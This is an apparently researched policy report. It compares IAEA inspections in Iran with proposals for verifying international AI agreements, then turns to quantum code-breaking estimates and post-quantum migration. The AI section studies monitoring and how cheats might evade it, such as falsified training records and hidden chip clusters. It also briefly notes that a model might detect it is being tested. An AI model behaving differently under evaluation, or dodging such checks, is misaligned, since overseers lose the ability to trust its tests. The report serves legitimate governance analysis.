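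In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA investigated, and its Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Sanctions followed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted much closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran gradually abandoned the limits and stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021.

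Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told the IAEA Board that inspectors had meanwhile found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with the investigation of undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month.

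Until then, inspectors had been in Iranian facilities almost every day, so the agency knew the declared stock in detail. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on the day the strikes began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest mainly from how the plants had been running. If Iran enriched the full 440.9 kg further, it would have enough for about ten bombs by the agency's measure. The agency thinks more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

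In July 2025 the agency reminded Iran that a check on its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the one-month goal (IAEA, 2026). In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities that autumn. On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had gone 17 months without checking the uranium.

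The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections once more. In June, after Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. The agency does not know the exact location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

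On 9 September 2026 the Board voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the statute says the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but that the Board had put off the report three times. Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore calls Council action unlikely.

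Grossi reported on 13 November that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. This is not evidence that Iran has done so. The uranium could be buried under rubble, in storage or on its way to a secret plant, and the agency cannot tell which. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

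Iran argues that it cannot give inspectors safe access to bombed sites, and that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. The IAEA replies that no circumstances can suspend a safeguards agreement. Iran's safety argument has some force at damaged plants, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no written report on its uranium, or why inspectors cannot visit most of the facilities that escaped the 2025 strikes.

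Iran's fear that inspections help its enemies is harder to dismiss. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The United States has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran thinks could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, but he cannot guarantee that inspected sites will not be bombed. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites* (2026).

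### What safeguards depend on

The method depends first on the material being scarce and measurable. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce because making them takes specialised plants. Both are also radioactive, so inspectors can identify and measure them. The material balance works only because a kilogram that leaves one plant must end up somewhere else.

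The number of plants also has to be small enough for inspectors to visit. A few hundred inspectors can manage some 1,300 locations, particularly since most hold nothing that a country could quickly turn into a bomb. Centrifuges have made inspection harder because a centrifuge plant needs much less space and electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s. Iran put one inside a mountain at Fordow.

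The IAEA makes its agreements with governments and relies on them to control everyone else. A company that runs a reactor has to admit inspectors because its government requires it. This works badly when a government cannot or will not control its citizens. For years the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies in several countries, and the IAEA did not discover his network.

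Finally, governments accept inspectors in return for benefits. Most want nuclear technology, and many also want to know that their neighbours are not building a bomb. These benefits have been enough for the great majority of countries, which had no strong wish for nuclear weapons, but they did not stop Iraq or North Korea. A government must also believe that letting inspectors in will not make its country easier to attack, and the strikes of 2025 and 2026 have made that harder for the IAEA to argue.

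## What could be checked in an agreement on AI

An AI model is a file of numbers that can be copied onto a few disks. Inspectors cannot weigh it or detect its radiation, and therefore could not start with the dangerous material itself, as the IAEA does. Most proposals have them count computer chips instead.

Frontier developers need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) names Taiwan's TSMC and the Netherlands' ASML as the main suppliers besides Nvidia. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, but a country would find it very hard to build one in secret.

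Developers also need electricity, data and algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), favors accounting for chips, because electricity has too many other uses and data and algorithms take up so little space. Baker is the researcher who compared the nuclear agreements, and Brundage is a co-author.

### What a training run looks like from outside

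Researchers use Nvidia's H100 as a reference chip. It can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second (1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If it averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size that outside analysts estimate for the largest runs of 2025, would need about 160,000 chips for 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 320.

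Each chip draws 700 watts, so the chips in the larger run need 112 megawatts (MW). If the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling raise the total to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the site needs about 208 MW, as much as a small city. The smaller run needs about 0.4 MW, as much as a large supermarket.

Scher and colleagues rate how well various methods would help one country find clusters of chips in another. The table shows some of their ratings, along with the power each cluster would need and the time it would take to do 10²⁴ operations, under the assumptions above.

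| Chips | Power | Time to do 10²⁴ operations | Satellite images | Electricity monitoring | Supply-chain records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | Somewhat useful | No use | Very useful |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 290 days | No use | No use | Very useful |
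| 16 | 0.02 MW | 5 years | No use | No use | Very useful |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit near today's frontier, because a 200 MW site is hard to hide. They would do little to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could pass it in a month, in a building that looks much like any other warehouse or office. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which divides every time in the table by about 2.5.

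### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards. Inspectors can count chips exactly, which they cannot do with plutonium stuck in pipes, but small gaps in the records still matter. If a country has five million chips and its records cover 99 per cent of them, 50,000 are unrecorded. That is less than a third of what the larger run needs but over 150 times what the smaller one needs.

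The biggest gap is in tracing chips sold before there is an international registry, which is still only a proposal. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records from manufacturers and server companies would help investigators trace other chips. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American chips to have a way to verify their location.

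A registry reveals how many chips each owner has and where they are. Baker and colleagues consider this information much less sensitive than the models themselves. They note that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A government might not find that comparison reassuring, because inspected sites in Iran have been struck.

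Satellite and electricity monitoring already exist, and they reveal few secrets that rivals could not discover anyway. Analysts can look for the substations, transmission lines and waste heat of a large data centre. But aluminium smelters also use enormous amounts of power, and satellites cannot show what is inside a building, just as they could not show what was inside missile silos in the 1970s. Somebody therefore has to visit suspicious sites.

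Inspectors who entered a building would recognise a data centre at once. They could count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras. The IAEA already uses similar methods at nuclear plants. Inspectors would need no new technology, but they would need a right of entry, which no AI treaty yet gives them. They would see the site's layout and hardware but would not have to see the software.

Inspectors could not tell what chips had been used for by looking at them. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no physical trace, whereas enriched uranium stays enriched. Occasional visits would also come too late. The IAEA aims to detect missing bomb material within a month, but 100,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in seven hours. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring at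 registered sites.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that run a finished one. A data centre with slow cables between its chips could therefore still answer users' questions, but it would be poorly suited to training a large model. This limit would work only until somebody found a way to train models over slow connections.

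### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to confirm that the owner has truthfully described what the chips were used for, that this use is allowed, and that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues warn that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the check that is easiest to defeat.

**On-chip mechanisms.** Some chips have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could keep a record of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties load encrypted data that only an agreed program can read. A government could then test a rival's model without seeing the model or revealing the test questions.

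Parts of this exist. Companies including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, according to Baker and colleagues. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a government that owns the chips can take them apart in its own laboratories.

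Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a more ambitious design that Ammann helped to propose in April 2025. A secure processor would monitor the data entering and leaving each AI chip, block forbidden computations, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Several governments would have to approve every change to the rules, because whoever controls them could also shut down a rival's data centres. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that on-chip mechanisms strong enough to deter a state from secretly breaking them would take two to five years to develop. As of late 2025, they knew of no significant progress.

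**Checking training records.** *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the data and code used between snapshots. An inspector could then pick a snapshot, repeat the next stretch of training and check whether the result matched the following snapshot, allowing for small rounding differences.

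Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the run rather than all of it. Suppose the developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 stretches in a record. If inspectors repeat 50 at random, they have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. If the developer has falsified only five, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Even a 5 per cent check is expensive for the largest models. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would need about 8,000 chips of their own for 90 days.

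This method is still a proposal. It would expose a developer's most valuable secrets (its model, data and code) unless the check took place on computers that both sides had secured. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that detecting code and data that a cheating developer had designed to pass a partial check was an open problem.

An accurate record of one training run also does not prove that the chips did no other work. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the site's power use and comparing it with what the declared work should have needed. As in a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error could hide a significant amount. If the estimate for a site with 160,000 chips could be wrong by 5 per cent, the owner could use 8,000 chips for something else, and these would do 10²⁴ operations in less than four days. Power sensors are therefore better suited to finding a large hidden run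 than a small one.

**Network monitoring.** Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through them, helping inspectors check that it matched the declared work. Both governments could examine the devices in advance, and technicians could add them to chips already in use. Because the copied data would be extremely sensitive, Baker and colleagues propose analysing it on a small, jointly secured cluster that outputs little more than the result of the check. When they wrote, suitable devices still had to be designed or found among existing products.

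**Whistleblowers and intelligence.** Spies, defectors and disgruntled employees have long provided information about secret weapons, and governments could rely on them without any new technology. Whistleblowers can report hidden chips, false records or forbidden research. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 92 per cent if 500 people work on it, and about 10 per cent if 20 do. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government that chooses loyal staff and threatens their families could make silence much more likely.

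Whistleblowers may also disclose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, so Baker and colleagues recommend private channels with a narrow scope. Intelligence agencies may know about a violation but be unable to prove it to others without revealing their sources. Even so, Baker and colleagues think methods based on people could be ready soonest. They think a cheat could probably get around devices on or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress.

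### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wrote the most detailed plan for putting these methods into a treaty. Their draft would stop general AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. MIRI proposes this because it considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

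| Activity | Rule in the draft | H100-class chips needed to reach the limit in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free | 3 |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 3 to 320 |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned | 32 |
| New training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned | 320 |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a registered site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals but many universities and small companies.

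An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and every decision would need the consent of both. A technical body would keep the registry, monitor chip factories and data centres, and maintain a list of permitted training methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a monitored run in writing before it could begin. The technical body could exempt activities such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit, unless a Council member vetoed the exemption.

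A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The host could not move a data centre in a day, but it could delete files. The greater weakness is that the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

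The timetable also looks too optimistic. The draft gives governments 120 days to find all clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them to registered sites. In an appendix to the same paper, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they outline steps towards one, starting with joint declarations and communication channels. Washington and Beijing took a small step of that kind with their AI incident channel in September 2026.

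RAND's research gives only some support for limits this low. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips running for several months. 3,000 H100s running for 90 days do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the draft's limit for new models. Even if all these methods worked as intended, inspectors could miss a run that the draft forbids.

### Better algorithms

A compute limit weakens as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁴ in six years, and about 220 H100s could do what takes 160,000 today.

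Governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same capabilities out of their owners' reach. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. A sudden discovery could force them to lower the limit faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

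*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the compute limit whenever a model reaches the same test scores with less compute. This would keep the limit up to date with published progress, but would not account for a method that somebody discovered and kept secret.

Scher and colleagues would go further and ban the research itself. Their draft restricts work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff in total, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences,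 and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI. Such a group would be far harder to detect than a data centre.

A better reply is to give the agreement a more modest aim. Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot permanently prevent any particular capability from spreading. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments and companies could prepare defences before others caught up. The available methods suit this aim much better. This approach will not satisfy anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, because no later defence would help.

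### Running and copying models

Developers can also make AI more capable after training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have improved many results by letting models reason for longer before answering. They can run many copies of a model on the same problem at once. A limit on training does not restrict either practice.

However, large-scale use also needs many chips. If one copy of a model needs eight chips, the 160,000 chips in the earlier example could run 20,000 copies, while an unregistered cluster of 16 could run two. A registry would still show where the largest operations could take place.

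Telling permitted use from forbidden use is harder. The same model may answer customers' questions and help design its successor on the same chips, with similar power consumption. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking for forbidden use would be more intrusive and might become impossible. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously need such checks. A year later Amodei cited AI's growing part in building its successors as a reason to slow down, so an agreement that covered only training would already leave out some of what worries him.

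Delay makes an agreement on AI harder to enforce, because no treaty can recall models that people have already downloaded. By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft treaty instead limits how much further training anyone may give these models, but 32 chips could reach that limit in 90 days, and inspectors would struggle to find so few.

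Scher and colleagues reply that governments should stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because after that they would have to control every computer able to run it. Stolen uranium is easier to contain because, unlike a model, it can't be copied. Developers could encrypt a secret model so that it ran only on approved chips, but engineers have yet to perfect the chip security this requires.

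### Why "safe enough" is harder to check than size

Most people want limits on AI because of what a model might do, which its size predicts poorly. A more direct rule would let a developer proceed once an international body had accepted its safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses compute limits instead because AI safety is still too poorly understood for such a rule.

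Tests cannot easily fill the gap. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and see no dangerous behaviour. If those requests are typical of real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three requests in 10,000 lead to dangerous behaviour. A model that receives a million requests a day could still behave dangerously nearly 300 times a day. The result is even weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that tests for known dangers miss failures nobody has thought of.

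Governments would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If the United States accepts a safety case and China does not, inspectors cannot settle the disagreement by measuring something. Both governments can, however, check whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, at least if they can find the chips.

A treaty could deal with part of the problem by requiring particular tests instead of a finding that the model is safe. Inspectors would check that the developer ran the tests on the model it was releasing and reported the scores honestly. The British pilot suggests that inspectors could do this without the developer handing over the model. But if the tests were badly chosen, the inspectors would certify an accurate score that was a poor measure of the danger.

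A compute limit is easier to check, but it may stop harmless projects and allow harmful ones. A medical model might need more than 10²⁴ operations, so the draft has exemptions. A much smaller model trained on weapons data could stay below the limit. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a good rule as a separate unsolved problem, because a badly chosen limit would not reduce the risk even with perfect inspection.

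### What inspectors would learn

Secrecy was a problem for nuclear inspectors too, but AI companies have more to lose from a single leak. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Anyone who copied it would have most of what the developer paid for and could use it immediately.

An inspector can check compliance with a rule without receiving a copy of the AI model. A jointly secured computing cluster could release only yes-or-no answers to the inspector's questions. Each answer contains one bit of information, and even 10,000 of them contain far too little to reconstruct a model. The cluster would serve the same purpose as the cloth that covered warheads during New START inspections, which let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design.

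The American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the cluster, and each might suspect that the other country's chips contained a hidden way to extract data. Baker and colleagues say that research is still needed on a method for checking a finished chip against its published design. Another approach is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say that such proofs still take too much computing power for most uses in AI.

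Military data centres are the hardest to check. They fit Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where close inspection exposes secrets. The draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated monitoring there. A government would probably put a secret AI project at such a site, and the American or Chinese government could then veto a challenge inspection.

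## The race to build a code-breaking quantum computer

A government can protect itself against another country's quantum computer by changing its own encryption. How soon it must do so depends on when someone builds a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, one that can break widely used public-key encryption. Nobody has come close, but estimates of how large the machine must be have fallen steeply since 2019.

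### How Shor's algorithm finds a key

An RSA key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them efficiently by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1, which then repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, so the next step is to calculate 2², which is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers take a little more arithmetic, and if the starting number (2 in this example) fails, the user tries another.

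RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number, and its pattern of remainders is usually far too long for an ordinary computer to reach the first repetition. A quantum computer puts an enormous number of steps into superposition and calculates all their remainders together. Measuring immediately would return one remainder at random, so the algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, which mostly cancels out answers that do not fit the pattern's length. An ordinary computer can then calculate the length from the result.

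Elliptic-curve keys rely on a different mathematical problem. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that many times. Shortcuts make this calculation quick, but nobody has published an efficient way to find the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm can do so efficiently on a quantum computer, using a similar search for repetition. Websites, messaging apps, electronic passports and software updates all rely on elliptic-curve keys, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). These keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them.

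Public-key methods mostly set up a connection and prove who is at the other end. The messages usually travel under a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses one key shared by both sides. Quantum computers are much less of a threat to symmetric ciphers. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum attack on the 128-bit version of AES would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, performed one after another. At a million steps a second, a single machine would need about 585,000 years.

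### Why engineers count physical qubits

Most estimates assume a physical qubit makes an error in about one operation in 1,000. At that rate, a quantum computer would have about a one in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 operations without an error, and breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. The computer therefore has to correct errors as it runs.

The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Engineers cannot copy a qubit or read it without disturbing it, so they spread its information over many physical qubits and repeatedly measure whether neighbours agree, which exposes errors without revealing the data. This helps only if the physical qubits' error rates are low enough. Google showed in 2024 that its qubits met this condition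 when the error rate of one logical qubit roughly halved each time its engineers enlarged the grid of physical qubits holding it.

The table gives the main estimates of what an attack would take. All of them are for a machine that checks for errors a million times a second.

| Published | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | One error in 1,000 operations, links between neighbours only |
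| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | Under a week | The same |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Weeks | The same error rate, but links between distant qubits |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | The same as in 2019 |
| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | "Cat" qubits that almost never suffer one of the two kinds of error |
| October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour | The same "cat" qubits |

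Craig Gidney of Google worked on the first two estimates. For the second, he adopted approximate arithmetic, which cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,190 to 1,399 but required many more operations. He also found ways to use fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, about 640 on average instead of 3,200.

The estimate of under 100,000 comes from Iceberg Quantum, an Australian company. It relies on codes that pack logical qubits much more densely but need connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build on a flat chip. Żarski and colleagues describe experiments with such codes as significant progress, but scaling them to a large processor is still difficult.

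The lowest figures need hardware that does not exist. Ordinary qubits suffer bit-flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase-flips, which spoil the relationship between the two parts of a superposition. A cat qubit, named after Schrödinger's cat, is a superconducting circuit designed to make bit-flips extremely rare, so that the machine only has to correct phase-flips. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to reduce the ratio to about 16 physical qubits for each logical one. But the calculation requires each qubit to go about 100 years between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were about an hour, the number of qubits needed would double to about 45,000. Most of the researchers work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, so they have an interest in the technology looking promising, though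 they state their assumptions openly.

An attack with fewer qubits also takes longer. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the same attack on RSA-2048 would take 1.25 hours with about 611,000 cat qubits.

Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, according to Żarski and colleagues. A machine with 1,000 would have to grow 500-fold to reach Google's figure for breaking elliptic-curve keys, and its qubits would have to stay accurate as it grew. Progress has also come from reducing the number of qubits an attack needs. From 2019 to 2025, the estimate for RSA-2048 fell by a factor of 22, which narrowed the gap as much as four or five doublings in machine size would have.

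The mathematics is still improving. Google withheld the details of its elliptic-curve attack, but three months later outside researchers published a design that needs similar resources. An open contest to improve the attack's most resource-intensive step followed, and by late July 2026 the best entry scored more than 50 per cent better than the reference design, though their resources are counted somewhat differently. Żarski and colleagues note that AI contributed to some of this progress. All the estimates describe the best published attack, so a better one may already exist.

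### Who is trying to build one

The US government spent roughly $1 billion a year on quantum research in the early 2020s, much of it under the National Quantum Initiative, which Congress created in 2018. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is assessing whether any company's design could become a useful quantum computer by 2033. In June 2026, President Trump issued two executive orders, one on quantum innovation and one on encryption.

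The European Commission launched its Quantum Flagship in 2018 with €1 billion for at least ten years. Germany and France later announced national programmes of about €2 billion and €1.8 billion, and Britain promised £2.5 billion over the ten years from 2024.

China does not publish its total spending. Analysts often quote $15 billion, but that figure is a sum of announcements that outsiders cannot check. State institutes lead the Chinese effort, especially the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. In 2025 its researchers presented a processor with 105 qubits, as many as Google's best-known chip. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in 2023 and gave the equipment to a university, so private companies matter less in this race than in China's AI industry.

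China has also invested heavily in quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys as quantum states so that eavesdropping leaves traces. Since 2017, the country has run a line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai. According to Żarski and colleagues, several other countries' security agencies consider the method suitable only for niche uses. The method works only over limited distances, long lines depend on relay stations that users have to trust, and it cannot prove who is at the other end.

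In its 2025 roadmap, IBM promised a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029 and one with 2,000 in 2033. The first would be too small to break either kind of key, but the second would exceed the 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits that Google's elliptic-curve attack needs. IonQ, a smaller American company, announced a target of two million physical qubits by 2030, roughly 20,000 times as many as it had in 2025. Companies publish such roadmaps partly to attract investors, and they advertise uses in chemistry, materials and logistics, not code-breaking. But a machine large enough for the most ambitious of those uses could probably run Shor's algorithm too.

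### What safety investment means here

The danger of a quantum computer is that its owner, or someone who gains access to it, will use it to read encrypted messages or forge signatures, not that it will attack anyone on its own. Builders can reduce this danger by controlling who uses the machine and by warning the public before it is ready. But most of the safety investment has to come from the people and organisations that rely on encryption, who must find every use of RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography in their systems and replace it with post-quantum cryptography.

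Defenses against a code-breaking quantum computer cannot wait until the machine exists, because intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic now and store it until they can read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, says that adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

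Under a rule proposed by the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca, an organisation has a problem if the time it needs to migrate plus the time its data must stay secret is longer than the time until the machine arrives. Suppose a hospital needs five years to migrate, its records must stay secret for ten, and the machine arrives in 12 years. A record sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 15, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it in year 12. Every record the hospital sends in the last three years of its migration is exposed. If the hospital could migrate in two years, nothing it sends from now on would be exposed.

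An attacker needs a code-breaking quantum computer when forging a signature, so organisations can usually replace signatures a little later than encryption. The exceptions are devices such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may check software updates with the same built-in key for decades.

In the AI race, a developer's precautions do not protect it if a careless rival causes a global disaster. But a bank that has migrated to quantum-resistant encryption is protected against any quantum computer, however recklessly it was built, as long as the new encryption is not broken. Each organisation that migrates also makes a code-breaking machine less valuable.

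Organisations that migrate do need others to cooperate. A browser and a website must both support a new method before they can use it, and patients depend on their hospital to protect their records. Some property has nobody to protect it, such as bitcoins whose owners have lost their private keys and cannot move them to safety. Babbush and colleagues estimate that more than 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old type of account that exposes its public key, and that up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoins may be dormant. Bitcoin users would have to agree on what to do about those coins, and some past proposals to increase the network's data capacity ended in a split.

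There is little sign that competition to build quantum computers has reduced spending on migration. The competition may even have helped migration, because each impressive result makes the threat more believable. In March 2026, the month it published its elliptic-curve estimate, Google brought forward its recommended date for completing migration to 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

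Secrecy is a more serious problem. A company would want to announce a record-breaking machine, but an intelligence agency that could read its rivals' messages would want to hide that ability so that they kept using the old encryption. Britain hid its success against the German Enigma cipher until 1974, almost 30 years after the war. Defenders may never learn that their encryption can be broken, so they have to set early deadlines for replacing it.

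### American deadlines and the state of migration

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks". It requires systems that the government classes as high-value assets or high-impact to use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

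The order makes the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the National Cyber Director responsible for coordinating federal agencies, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) sets out how agencies should carry out the order, but does not apply to national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks. Those systems follow the NSA's rules. A policy that predates the order requires all new equipment for them to use approved quantum-resistant methods from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*.

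Organisations already have post-quantum standards to migrate to. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for digital signatures. Widely used software such as OpenSSL and Java now supports post-quantum methods. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human-initiated traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement.

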